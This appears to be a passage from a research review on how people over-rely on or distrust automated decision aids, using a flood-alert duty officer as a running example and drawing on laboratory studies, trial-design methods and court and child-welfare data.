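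A person may make an error of commission because they never check the instruments, check them but trust the aid more, or look at the contradictory reading without taking it in. These lapses look the same from outside but call for different responses. Requiring the duty officer to ring the deputy at the bridge could help if she never made the call, but not if she rang, heard that the river was falling and evacuated anyway.

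### Whether expertise protects

Students in a simulator have little skill to neglect, so testing professionals was the obvious next step. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, whose instruments are computer screens, fly scenarios that allowed both kinds of error, and the pilots made both. Telling some pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other cues and made fewer errors, but this feeling was not randomly assigned, so they may have been more careful people to begin with.

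Gouraud and colleagues cite two studies of air traffic controllers who passively monitored traffic. In one, controllers watching recorded traffic were poor at detecting conflicts between aircraft. In the other, controllers answered questions about the traffic more slowly and remembered less of it as it grew heavier. These experiments concern monitoring traffic, not accepting advice, but they suggest that professional skill does not keep people alert when they have no active part in the work.

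Expertise makes officials better at checking a recommendation. An experienced officer who looks at the river gauges will know what they mean, whereas a novice may not. But the experiments with professionals suggest that expertise does much less to ensure that officials check at all.

Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey drew the two lines of research together in their 2010 review. They argued that complacency and automation bias overlap because both arise from the way people divide their attention, and that both occur in experts as well as novices. For example, if the flood tool issues no alert and the officer makes an error of omission by not looking at the river, a complacency researcher would say that she monitored too little, and an automation bias researcher would say that she relied on the lack of an alert instead of searching herself. Merritt and colleagues report that Parasuraman and Manzey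 also consider that favouring manual tasks over the automated one may be rational, not merely lazy, especially when the aid is highly reliable.

Attention explains only part of this, however. A pilot who reads an instrument that contradicts the computer and still obeys the computer has paid attention but given the computer too much weight. Distrust also involves how much weight a person gives to advice.

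### Rejecting good advice

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) gave this opposite error its usual name, algorithm aversion. In their experiments, some participants watched a statistical model make forecasts, some watched a person make them, and others saw both or neither. All then chose whether to base their pay on the model's future forecasts or the person's. Those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person. People lost confidence in the model faster than in a human forecaster who made the same mistake.

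Some loss of confidence after an error is reasonable, as the Beta model of the previous section implies. The mistake is to abandon the tool for a less accurate method. For example, the duty officer might judge cloudbursts correctly half the time, while the tool is right three times in four. If a false alarm leads her to rely on her own judgement instead, she will make, on average, 25 fewer correct decisions in every hundred.

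A common explanation is that people expect machines to be perfect. Merritt and colleagues split this expectation into the belief that automation performs very well and the belief that it either works perfectly or does not work at all. In earlier research they cite, only the all-or-nothing belief predicted how far people's trust fell after an error. This distinction would matter in a briefing on a new flood tool, since an officer can believe the tool is excellent and also know that it will sometimes be wrong.

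High expectations may even make people's estimates of reliability more accurate. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people managed a simulated warehouse with automation that was always 75% reliable. The experimenters told different groups that it was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable. Those who heard 60% or 75% underestimated its reliability, while those who heard 90% gave more accurate estimates. The exaggeration seems to have cancelled the extra weight that people give to errors. Overstating reliability would be a risky policy for a county, because an officer who learned that the vendor had inflated the figure might not believe the next one.

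People also penalise human advisers for errors. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, had 157 people plan a course schedule with a simulated academic adviser. In some versions the adviser at first overlooked an invalid course, and either the adviser or an AI assistant corrected the mistake. Every participant received a correct schedule, but those who saw the mistake trusted the adviser less and were less willing to use the adviser again. Seeing the AI make the correction did not raise trust in the AI. The AI never made an error, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have judged it more harshly than the adviser. The results suggest that a tool that corrects officials' mistakes may gain little trust from the people those officials serve.

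### When people prefer the algorithm

Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) found the reverse of algorithm aversion in experiments on numerical estimates and forecasts. Lay people gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced forecasters used the algorithm's advice less than lay people did, which made the forecasters less accurate.

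The two sets of results are compatible because Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion mainly among people who had seen the algorithm err, whereas Logg and colleagues studied people who had not. A duty officer in her first winter would also not have seen the tool err, but she would have some expertise and her own judgment of the river, both of which reduced the preference for the algorithm in Logg's experiments. After the tool's first false alarm, she would have another reason to ignore it.

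Reliance also depends on the task. According to Zhang and colleagues, people relied on automation more under severe time pressure, and people searching images used an aid more often when the experimenter labelled the task difficult, whether or not it was. When the supposedly difficult task also carried a higher reward, they relied more on themselves. In an evacuation, the difficulty and time pressure might increase an official's reliance on automation while the high stakes might reduce it, so these findings do not predict what the official would do.

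Relying more on an aid under pressure does not guarantee good results. In one study that Zhang and colleagues cite, an aid offset part of the harm from time pressure, but people using it still performed worse than the aid would have alone, so they must have overruled some of its correct advice.

Over-reliance and distrust can also appear within a single experiment. Gegoff and colleagues gave 193 people, mostly students, 120 missions in which an aid recommended one of two uncrewed vehicles. The aid was right 65% of the time for some participants and 90% for others. Participants had 60 seconds to accept or reject each recommendation and then learned whether it had been correct. Those with the 90% aid decided faster and more accurately and reported more trust, but they were more likely to accept wrong advice. Those with the 65% aid were more likely to reject correct advice. When the display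 showed in more detail how the aid had reached its scores, the 65% group no longer rejected correct advice more often, but the 90% group still accepted wrong advice more often.

Because participants were randomly assigned, the two groups differed in temperament and training only by chance, so the aid's reliability caused the difference in results. A county that buys a more reliable tool should therefore expect fewer mistakes overall, with a larger share of them coming from uncritical acceptance of the tool's recommendations.

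### When an aid may be worse than none

Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon pooled earlier experiments to estimate how reliable an aid must be before it helps. Their estimate is usually quoted as about 70%, though Zhang and colleagues give it as 70 to 75%. Below that level, people with the aid may perform worse than people without it, because they often keep using it to save effort for other tasks.

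The figure is an average over laboratory tasks, and the true threshold must depend on how good a person is without help. Suppose she follows the aid on a fraction f of occasions, whether it is right or wrong, and otherwise uses her own judgement. If the aid is right with probability r and she is right with probability h, then

her accuracy = f × r + (1 − f) × h

The aid helps only if its accuracy, r, is greater than the officer's accuracy without it, h. Suppose the duty officer's tool is right 75% of the time and she follows it on 80% of occasions. In slow winter floods, which she reads correctly 85% of the time on her own, her accuracy falls to 77%. In cloudbursts, which she reads correctly only 50% of the time on her own, it rises to 70%. If she can tell when the tool's advice is wrong, she will reject it, so the tool can help even when r is somewhat below h.

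In their own experiment, Zhang and colleagues had 36 university students sort shapes into two categories with an aid that was right 82% of the time, with one that was right 50% of the time, and with no aid. Each condition took about an hour and 400 trials. The 50% aid was no better than chance, and students responded more slowly with it than when they worked alone. The 82% aid was comfortably above the supposed threshold, but it did not make them significantly faster. Its benefits appeared mainly on the difficult shapes.

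The 70% figure is also easy to misapply to warnings. Reliability in such experiments usually means the share of all the aid's judgements that are right, including its judgements that nothing is wrong. A flood tool that issues 40 alerts in ten years, 32 of them false, has a positive predictive value of only 20%. Yet if it misses no floods, it is right on more than 99% of days, and the cost-loss rule may justify acting on every alert. An official who had heard that aids below 70% are harmful, and who counted only the alerts, would reject a useful tool.

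### Learning over dozens of trials

The experiments on aversion mostly gave people one chance to react to an error. Others gave each person dozens of decisions in a row to see how their behaviour changed. Patricia Kahr and colleagues (2023) asked people to estimate the prison sentence in 20 criminal cases with advice from an AI model, which was accurate for some participants and inaccurate for others. People trusted the accurate model more, and over the session their reported trust in it rose while their use of its advice did not decline. Twenty cases were enough for people's trust to reflect the model's quality, even in a field where most people know little. Biswas and colleagues cite work by Kahr's group in which people's earlier interactions with the model also strongly influenced how much they relied on it.

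Researchers can study such earlier experience by changing an aid's reliability partway through an experiment. In a simulated X-ray task that Zhang and colleagues describe, the aid began at 100%, 60% or 80% reliability and was then 80% reliable for everyone. Participants revised their estimates of its reliability in the right direction, and those with high expectations of automation reacted more strongly to the changes. Revising an estimate may not improve decisions, though. In another experiment, people's adjustments to an aid's changing reliability did not significantly predict how well they performed or how many of its failures they caught.

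Many modern tools also report a confidence level, which can be inaccurate. A flood model may put the chance of flooding at 90% when the river floods on only 60% of such occasions. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested whether people can learn to correct for such errors. The study recruited 200 people online and showed each of them 50 brief animations of coloured dots. Each time, an AI gave the colour with the most dots and its confidence in that answer, and the participant judged whether the AI was right. Unknown to the participants, each colour had the same number of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only useful information. The AI was right half the time, and participants learned the answer after every trial. The median participant finished in about nine minutes.

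Li and Steyvers randomly assigned people to one of four versions of the AI. The standard AI was usually right when its stated confidence was above 50%. The overconfident AI was usually right only when its confidence was above 75%, and the underconfident AI was usually right whenever its confidence was above 25%. The reversed AI was more likely to be right when its confidence was low.

| Version of the AI | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
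|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People learned to discount the overconfident AI just as well as they learned to read the standard one, but many struggled with the reversed AI. In that group, 44% of participants were still at or below 60% accuracy over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups. According to the researchers' model, most of these people had learned to ignore the misleading numbers and were left guessing.

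The model describes how a participant converts the AI's stated confidence c into her own belief v that it is right:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is her general trust in the AI and w is how much she heeds its confidence. After each answer she adjusts both in proportion to her surprise, the difference between the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) and v. The change in w is also proportional to log(c / (1 − c)), so she adjusts w more after a high-confidence error than after a low-confidence one.

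The average participant started with b at 0.60 and w at 0.69, so she put the probability that the AI was right at 89% when it claimed 90%, and at 65% when it claimed 50%. If the AI claims 90% and is wrong, and she learns at a rate of 0.18 (a value chosen here for illustration), her belief drops to 76% for the next claim of 90%, but only to 61% for the next claim of 50%. A duty officer who learned this way would, after one confident false alarm, lose the most trust in the tool's confident alerts. That would be appropriate if the tool is overconfident, but harmful if it was merely unlucky.

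Li and Steyvers made learning easy in some respects. The AI's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones so well that a perfect learner could have judged 97% of trials correctly. Confidence in real forecasts is rarely as reliable a guide. Half of the AI's answers were wrong, which gave people many errors to learn from. The duty officer would need more than twelve years to receive 50 alerts.

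In the analysis by Biswas and colleagues, two thirds of the beliefs reported by 240 participants did not change after feedback, and 76.4% changed by less than five points. Reports were more likely to change when the outcome differed greatly from what the person had expected. These results need not contradict the quick learning in Li and Steyvers's study, because the two studies measured beliefs differently. Li and Steyvers inferred beliefs from choices between "correct" and "wrong", whereas Biswas and colleagues asked participants to set a number from 0 to 100, which they could leave alone after a small change of mind.

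A sensible learner would produce roughly that pattern. Someone who believes an AI is right 90% of the time learns much more from an error than from another correct answer. One study also used three kinds of work, while the other used 50 near-identical trials. The results are therefore consistent with people learning quickly from a single clear signal, and more slowly or less visibly when the work changes. An official's emergencies are more like the mixed tasks.

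When Zhang and colleagues randomly mixed aids of different reliability within the same session, each aid's reliability had less influence on people's performance, and the correctness of the particular suggestion had more influence. Emergency officials who receive alerts from a flood model, a fire-detection camera and a traffic system might have similar trouble remembering how reliable each one has been.

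### What controlled reliability makes possible

Experimenters can establish causes that are hard to identify in a working office. If dispatchers in one city follow their software more than those in another, the reason may be better software, less experienced staff or stricter managers. Parasuraman, Gegoff and their colleagues changed only the reliability of the automation. They also knew whether each piece of advice was right, so they could distinguish participants who followed only good advice from those who followed all of it. And they could present more failures in an hour than a duty officer might see in a decade.

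Most of the participants were easy to recruit. Gegoff and colleagues' volunteers were 20.6 years old on average, and Zhang and colleagues' students were between 18 and 28. Li and Steyvers' online participants were older, averaging 43, and earned a one-cent bonus for each correct answer, so a mistake cost them almost nothing. The pilots and air traffic controllers were the closest to emergency officials in training and responsibility, but they worked in simulations where nobody could be hurt.

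Zhang and colleagues excluded four of their 36 students because, on difficult shapes, they got fewer than half of the trials right when the better aid was wrong. The researchers took this as a sign that the four were not engaged in the task. But a student who over-relied on the aid would also have scored this low, so the exclusion may have removed the most over-reliant students.

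## What a single session cannot measure

Nearly everyone in the experiments described so far used the aid for the first time on the day they were tested. The duty officer may still be using her flood tool in twelve years, and by then she may have learned its weaknesses, stopped checking it or begun to ignore it. Her ability to assess the river without it may also have changed. An hour-long experiment can detect only the beginnings of these changes.

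Few trials look for such changes. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials, published between January 2023 and June 2026, that compared decisions made with and without an algorithm's help. Every trial included people who used the algorithm more than once, yet only 51 (18.6%) examined whether its effect changed with repeated use or lasted after researchers took it away. Three quarters of the trials took place in a laboratory or used invented cases, and in the median trial each person made 28 decisions. The 18.6% is approximate because an AI tool did the searching and first reading, and only one person checked its work, changing its answer on repeated use for 36 trials.

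### Four effects of an aid

Wang and Baiocchi define four effects, each of which compares officials at the same event who have different histories with the aid. A hypothetical example shows how they differ:

| Officials at their fiftieth event | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Never had the aid (N) | 80% |
| Have the aid for the first time (F) | 88% |
| Have had the aid at all fifty events (L) | 82% |
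| Had the aid at the first 49 events and lose it now (W) | 76% |

The effects, in percentage points, are:

- global effect: τ = L − N = 82 − 80 = +2
- immediate effect: δ = F − N = 88 − 80 = +8
- habituation effect: Δ = L − F = 82 − 88 = −6
- skilling effect: λ = W − N = 76 − 80 = −4

The global effect is always the sum of the immediate and habituation effects, here 8 − 6 = 2.

A one-session trial compares people using the aid for the first time with people working without it. Its result would be +8, or eight more correct decisions in every hundred. A county that bought the tool on this evidence would expect that gain to continue, but by the fiftieth event the gain would be two. The trial would have measured the immediate effect accurately, but the county needed to know the global effect.

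The aid's immediate effect can itself change over the years, for instance if officials gain experience or floods become harder to judge. If it rose from +5 points at the county's first event to +8 in the twelfth year, while habituation subtracted six points, the global effect would fall from +5 to +2. A comparison of the first year with the twelfth would therefore understate the effect of repeated use, showing a loss of three points instead of six.

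The skilling effect matters when the power fails or the vendor goes out of business. It also distorts the result if a manager tests the tool by switching it off for some events to see how much worse her staff do. She would compare 82% with 76% and credit the tool with six points. Only two of those points are a gain over never having had the tool, and the other four are skill her staff have lost. Wang and Baiocchi call the evidence on whether such losses occur nascent, and the next section covers attempts to measure them.

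Following officials for longer would reveal lost skill only if somebody also tested them without the aid. In a short position paper, *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, de Jong (2026) points out that existing long-term studies have examined whether people rely on AI appropriately, but have not established whether they keep the ability to reason without it. An official could follow the tool exactly when she should and still forget how to interpret a gauge.

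A negative habituation effect can also have opposite causes. Suppose advice leads first-time users to change their decision in 16 of every 100 events, 12 times for the better and 4 for the worse, which gives the +8. Long-time users in one county change theirs in 30 events, 16 for the better and 14 for the worse. Those in another county change theirs in only 4 events, 3 for the better and 1 for the worse. Both counties end up at +2, but officials in the first have come to follow the tool too readily, while those in the second mostly ignore it. Training officials to be more sceptical could help the first county but would probably harm the second.

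Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out which has happened, and agreement rates would also help. If the advice never pushes anyone away from the tool's answer, long-time users in the first county agree with the tool 30 percentage points more often than officials who never had it, while in the second county the difference is only four points.

### Randomising each decision

Many researchers who cannot recruit enough people show each participant the advice on a random selection of cases and hide it on the rest. Of the 274 trials, 52 randomised individual decisions in this way. The method needs fewer participants because each person is compared with herself, so differences in skill between people matter less. The comparison becomes unreliable when people adapt to the aid.

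Someone who sees advice on half of her cases gets half the exposure of permanent use, so any habituation is weaker. Seeing that advice can also change how she handles her other cases, which then no longer show how a person without the tool would decide. Suppose, in the worked example, that half of the exposure has half of the effect. At the fiftieth event, officials in such a trial would be right 85% of the time with advice (midway between 88% and 82%) and 78% of the time without it (midway between 80% and 76%). The trial would therefore show a gain of 7 percentage points, while the gain from permanent use is 2. Three of the extra five points come from weaker habituation and two from lost skill in the unaided decisions.

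Raji and Liu had described the problem a year earlier in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025). They discuss an experiment by Kosuke Imai and colleagues in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge making pretrial release decisions saw risk scores only for defendants with even case numbers. Raji and Liu propose that a judge's readiness to follow such scores depends on the scores she has already seen. She may follow them more if more of her cases have one, because people like to decide consistently. She may follow them less if many scores are high, because she can act on only a limited number, or if she has seen many turn out wrong.

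Scores can be allocated to a pair of identical judges in two ways that produce the same number of scored cases. Both judges can see scores on half of their cases, or one can see them on every case and the other on none. Suppose the scores recommend detention 20 points more often than the judges would on their own. When a judge disagrees with a score, she follows it anyway 30% of the time if she has seen no scores before, 55% if she sees them on half of her cases, and 80% if she sees them on all. Scores then raise detention in scored cases by 11 points (0.55 × 20) in the first arrangement and by 16 points (0.80 × 20) in the second. A trial that used the first arrangement would therefore understate the effect of scoring every case. If high scores use up a judge's capacity to respond, the trial would instead overstate the effect, because she would see twice as many high scores once every case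 was scored.

Imai and colleagues tested whether earlier cases in their data affected later ones and found nothing statistically significant. Raji and Liu argue that the test could not have detected this kind of effect, because it reshuffles the order of the cases but leaves half of them with scores. After many cases, the judge's average exposure to scores settles near one half and her behaviour settles too, so the order makes no difference, even if she would act quite differently with a score on every case. An emergency office that ran the same test on its own logs would have the same problem.

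Raji and Liu also simulated several judges using the Dane County data. Changing which judges saw the scores changed the estimated effect on decisions by up to ten times for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. The researchers programmed the simulated judges' responses, so the simulation shows how large the error could be if real judges behave this way, but it isn't evidence that they do.

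### Which way the error runs

Whereas Raji and Liu mainly examined effects on the decisions themselves, Wang and Baiocchi examined whether the decisions were correct. They worked out the error for three simple processes, all based on the chance that a person's decision agrees with the tool's recommendation. For growing automation bias it is

chance of agreement = q₀ + β₁Z + β₂ZS

Here q₀ is how often she would agree without seeing the advice, and Z is 1 if she sees it and 0 if she doesn't. S measures her earlier exposure on a scale from 0 to 1. β₁ is the immediate effect of advice on agreement, and β₂ is the further effect of experience. Because β₂ is positive, she agrees more often as she gains experience, whether the advice is right or wrong.

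If alert fatigue is growing, β₂ is negative and S rises only when the official has seen wrong advice, so each error makes her less likely to agree next time. If calibration is growing, experience makes her more likely to agree with right advice and less likely to agree with wrong advice.

Suppose the tool is right 75% of the time and an official's unaided decisions match its recommendations 60% of the time. She is then right 55% of the time on her own (0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4). When she first sees the advice, her agreement rises to 80% and her accuracy to 65%. With values of β₂ chosen for illustration (0.2, −0.8 and 0.2), the long-run results are:

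| Process | Accuracy after long use | True global effect | Result of a trial that shows half of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing automation bias | 75% | +20 | +15 |
| Growing alert fatigue | 55% | 0 | +5 |
| Growing calibration | 85% | +30 | +20 |

If automation bias grows, the trial understates the tool's benefit, because in this model three out of four additional agreements are with correct advice. The trial also understates the benefit if calibration improves, because participants get only half of the practice.

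Alert fatigue is the one case in which the trial overestimates the tool's benefit. Its participants see half as many errors as permanent users would, so they keep following recommendations that permanent users would eventually ignore. Wang and Baiocchi find that, among tools that are better than chance, the overestimate is largest for one that is right 75% of the time. A more accurate tool makes too few mistakes to cause much fatigue, while people lose less by ignoring a less accurate one.

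These directions depend on the models' assumptions. In the first two, agreement is unrelated to whether the tool is right, which implies that no official can be more accurate than the tool. But the duty officer reads slow winter floods better than her tool. In those floods, growing automation bias would lower her accuracy, and a trial that diluted that bias would overstate the tool's value. All three models also leave out the skilling effect. A negative effect would push the trial's result upwards, as it did in the worked example. The alert fatigue model also assumes that people learn whether the advice was right before their next decision, but an officer who has evacuated a park may never find out.

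### The stepped double wedge

To measure all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial. An ordinary stepped wedge trial introduces a treatment to different groups at different times. The double version also withdraws it from other groups at different times, and it keeps one group that always has the aid and one that never does. For three events, the schedule is:

| Group | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
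|---|---|---|---|
| Always | aid | aid | aid |
| Never | no aid | no aid | no aid |
| Starts at event 2 | no aid | aid | aid |
| Starts at event 3 | no aid | no aid | aid |
| Stops at event 2 | aid | no aid | no aid |
| Stops at event 3 | aid | aid | no aid |

At event 3, the "always" group provides L, the "never" group provides N, the group that starts at event 3 provides F, and the group that stops at event 3 provides W. Because assignment to the groups is random, differences between them reflect their history with the aid, apart from random variation.

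The design needs two groups for every event, so a trial of fifty events needs at least 100 people. Wang and Baiocchi also calculate the group sizes that minimize the worst possible error, and these require more people. With 100 people, each group would have only one official, and one right or wrong decision provides almost no evidence about a difference of four points. By the usual sample-size formula, a trial would need about 1,700 officials in each of the two groups for an 80% chance of detecting the −4 skilling effect at one event. Averaging over many events would reduce that number, but the trial would still need more officials than a county office has.

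Giving some people the aid throughout and others none is more efficient than the double wedge for estimating the global effect alone. Randomising each decision gives biased estimates, but their total error can still be smaller than the double wedge's because they vary less by chance. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of growing automation bias, the double wedge had the smaller total error only with about 175 people or more when long exposure raised agreement by 20 points, and only with about 3,700 or more when it raised agreement by 5 points. For alert fatigue, it needed about 5,800 people at the strongest effect they simulated. A small agency that wants only one average may reasonably choose one of the alternatives, but it won't be able to separate the other three effects without further assumptions.

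### Applying the design to emergencies

At four alerts a year, even a trial of ten events would last two and a half years. It would also need at least 20 officials, more than most counties have on their duty rota, so researchers would have to combine counties whose rivers behave differently. Because the design counts events and ignores the time between them, they would also have to decide whether an official's tenth alert in one stormy month is equivalent to a tenth after two quiet years.

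It also assumes that officials don't influence one another. Duty officers hand over shifts, share an office and tell each other about false alarms. They may also compete for the same boats, so one officer's response to an alert can limit another's. Wang and Baiocchi suggest randomising whole sites where such influence is likely. A trial of ten events would then need at least 20 counties instead of 20 officials.

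Updates are a more basic difficulty, because the design assumes that the algorithm stays the same throughout. If the vendor updates the flood model every year, each version produces only about four alerts. Researchers could ask the county to keep the old version during the trial, but then residents would go without better forecasts.

The design also requires the tool to run in the background while some officials decide without seeing its recommendations, so that researchers can compare the recommendations with the officials' decisions. If the tool recommended evacuation one night while an officer in the "never" group was on duty, someone would have to justify hiding the recommendation from her.

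Another assumption is that advice affects the result only through the decision in the current case. After a needless evacuation last year, some residents may stay home this year, so this year's result depends partly on an earlier decision. In Galveston County, the system alerts residents directly and can affect the result without any decision by an official. Researchers could avoid both problems by scoring the official's decision instead of the harm to residents, if they can establish which decision was right.

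Dispatch centres fit the design better because a dispatcher may take more calls in a week than the duty officer gets alerts in ten years. Researchers in Copenhagen have already run a randomised trial of automated alerts on live calls.

### What simulation exercises could supply

Emergency offices already run exercises, and studying officials during one would remove several of these obstacles. The organisers can keep one version of the tool, decide in advance which floods are real in the scenario, and withhold the advice without endangering anyone. They could run ten simulated floods in two days. A ten-event double wedge has twenty groups, so twenty officials would be enough to put one in each, and sixty would give an average of three.

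A two-day exercise would miss much of how repeated emergencies affect people. Participants expect a flood, so the exercise would be a poor test of whether they take the absence of an alert to mean there is no danger, a habit that may develop over thousands of uneventful days. They learn within minutes whether the tool was right, and they don't go months without using it and forget how it behaves. They also know that their decisions can't cause a resident to drown and that they won't have to explain to an inquiry why they overrode the advice. Two days with a tool are unlikely to erode a skill that took twenty years to acquire, so a skilling effect near zero would not rule out a loss of skill over longer use.

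Exercises may be more useful for testing officials who gain their experience of the tool in real work. A state could introduce the tool to its counties in random order and bring officials from counties with and without it to the same simulated floods each year. Each official would decide several floods alone and then several with the tool. Officials from counties without the tool would supply N and F, and those from counties with it would supply W and L. The unaided floods must come first so that officials from counties without the tool are still new to it when they decide alone. For the same reason, counties still waiting for the tool would have to send different people each year. The comparison would end once every county had the tool, and updates to the tool would still complicate it. But the random order would prevent better-staffed counties from simply adopting the tool first.

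The yearly exercise could also show whether safeguards keep working. De Jong warns that prompts meant to make people think for themselves may become less effective as users learn to answer them automatically. If the duty officer had to enter her own forecast before seeing the tool's recommendation, she might work it out carefully at the first exercise but type whatever number came to mind by the fifth.

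## Studies that follow users for weeks, months or years

Courts and child-protection agencies gave their officials risk scores years before most emergency offices had anything similar, and kept records of what those officials then decided. These records are the closest substitute for following emergency officials through many events. Researchers could rarely choose at random who received the scores, so the records are better evidence that behaviour changed than of why it changed. Studies of other workers are smaller and mostly shorter, but some also asked people how much they trusted the tool.

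### Bail decisions in Kentucky

In Kentucky, a judge decides whether an arrested person can go home before trial and whether they must post bail first. The state has used some form of algorithm in these decisions since the 1970s, according to *Roadblock to Reform*, an American Constitution Society brief by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac. A 2011 law made risk assessment mandatory, with the explicit goal of reducing the jail population.

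Stevenson analysed more than a million criminal cases in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). In the first months after the law, the share of people whom judges released without bail rose by 13 percentage points, with a larger rise among defendants the tool rated as low or moderate risk. By the beginning of 2016, less than five years later, more than half of the initial rise had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept (2020). An evaluation that stopped after six months would have missed this decline.

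The total number of people released before trial rose only slightly, presumably because many of those now released without bail would otherwise have paid it. Missed court dates and crimes by people awaiting trial also increased, which may be one reason the judges reverted. A judge hears about it when someone she released is arrested again, but she never learns which of the people she jailed would have stayed out of trouble. Suppose 90 of 100 low-risk defendants would cause no problems. She sees ten failures if she releases them all but none if she jails them all, and she can't tell the 90 needless detentions from the ten justified ones. Her experience would push her towards detention even if the tool's ratings were accurate.

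The decline may also have happened because the pressure of a new law wore off. Kentucky also replaced its own scoring tool with a national one, the Public Safety Assessment, in 2013, so the decline covers judges' experience of two tools. Court files don't record what judges thought of the scores, so the decline does not establish that they trusted the scores less.

### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia introduced a statewide risk score for sentencing in July 2002. It covered people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences for whom the state's voluntary guidelines recommended jail or prison. A probation officer or prosecutor filled in a checklist that gave points for age, gender, employment, criminal record and other factors. The state set a cutoff to pick out the lowest-risk quarter. If a person's total fell below it, a ticked box on the cover sheet recommended an alternative such as probation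 or a shorter term, but the judge could ignore the recommendation.

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) tested whether a tool's recommendation for diversion affected sentencing by comparing defendants just below the risk score cutoff with those just above it. The two groups had almost the same risk, so a jump in sentences at the cutoff must come from the recommendation. Defendants just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Yet fewer than half of all defendants the tool recommended for diversion received it, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

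Judges could reject the advice without giving a written justification. Virginia asks for one when a sentence falls outside the guidelines, but both the ordinary sentence and the lighter alternative counted as inside them. If a duty officer had to explain every override to her director, her use of a tool might decline more slowly for that reason alone.

Stevenson and Doleac took the decline as a sign that judges did not find the scores useful. Their other results suggest that many judges also disagreed with the purpose of the scores. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gave them high scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. Introducing the scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, the increase was 15 points. In the published version,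 Stevenson and Doleac (2024) likewise conclude that judges departed from the advice in systematic ways that suggest they had their own goals.

This complicates the idea of appropriate reliance. A judge who sends a high-risk 19-year-old home has rejected good advice if the only goal is to prevent crime, but she may have decided correctly if the court also considers a teenager less to blame. An emergency official could face the same conflict when a flood tool recommends evacuating a nursing home. She might believe the forecast but keep the residents upstairs because moving frail people at night can kill some of them, and a log would record only that she had overridden the tool.

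Stevenson and Doleac hypothesize that low scores also protected judges from blame, which made them more willing to be lenient. Virginia introduced a separate tool for sex offenders that could recommend only longer sentences. Sentences rose for defendants just above its cutoffs, but the average sentence fell. Judges told the researchers that releasing someone who then reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than jailing someone who would not have. The hypothesis fits the earlier point that an official might follow advice because it is easier to defend at an inquiry.

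The Virginia data are a limited measure of judges' trust for two reasons. About 88% of felony convictions came from guilty pleas, many of which fixed the sentence in advance, so the data combine prosecutors' use of the scores with judges' use. Reoffending is also very hard to predict. Even under ideal conditions, the researchers' own predictions explained less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended. Judges may therefore have lost little by gradually ignoring the scores, and the researchers found no robust evidence that the scores had reduced reoffending.

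### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made it possible to test whether officials could tell a good score from a bad one, which neither court study had done. Staff there who take calls about suspected child abuse or neglect decide whether the county should investigate. In 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses government records to score each case from 1 to 20, with higher scores for greater risk. For some families, the tool miscalculated some of the inputs, so the screen showed the wrong score.

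Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores afterwards and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions staff had made. After the county introduced the tool, decisions moved closer to its scores, so the staff were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding the tool required a supervisor's approval.

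The result contrasts with the flight-simulator experiments, in which students followed wrong instructions even though correct instruments were in front of them. The call screeners did this work for a living, had heard the caller's account, and could look up the family's history themselves, so a score of 18 for a family with little in its record could have struck them as odd. The finding is encouraging for a duty officer who can check the tool by ringing a deputy at the bridge, but less so if a stuck gauge feeds both the tool and the screen on which she checks it.

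In this study, a score was "wrong" if it differed from what the model should have calculated, whether or not the model would have been right about the child. The researchers also compared decisions before and after the tool arrived, but did not test whether staff became better or worse at spotting faulty scores over the years. Their results show that experienced officials can use a tool daily without following it blindly, but not how long that lasts.

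### How closely these decisions resemble emergencies

Judges, call screeners and duty officers repeatedly make the same type of decision, with incomplete information and the possibility of serious harm. They rarely find out what would have happened if they had chosen differently. The public is also likely to blame them far more for one kind of error than for the other, though which kind depends on the job. A judge is less exposed to blame if she detains someone, whereas a duty officer can be criticized for evacuating a park needlessly and much more harshly for failing to evacuate it.

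Court and hotline staff use their tools on ordinary working days, so they can form habits quickly, whereas the duty officer might go three months without an alert. She also has forty minutes to decide, while a sentencing judge has time to read the file. And because a flood affects a whole town at once, she may be handling road closures and phone calls at the same time. People in the laboratory stopped checking automation when they had to do several tasks at once.

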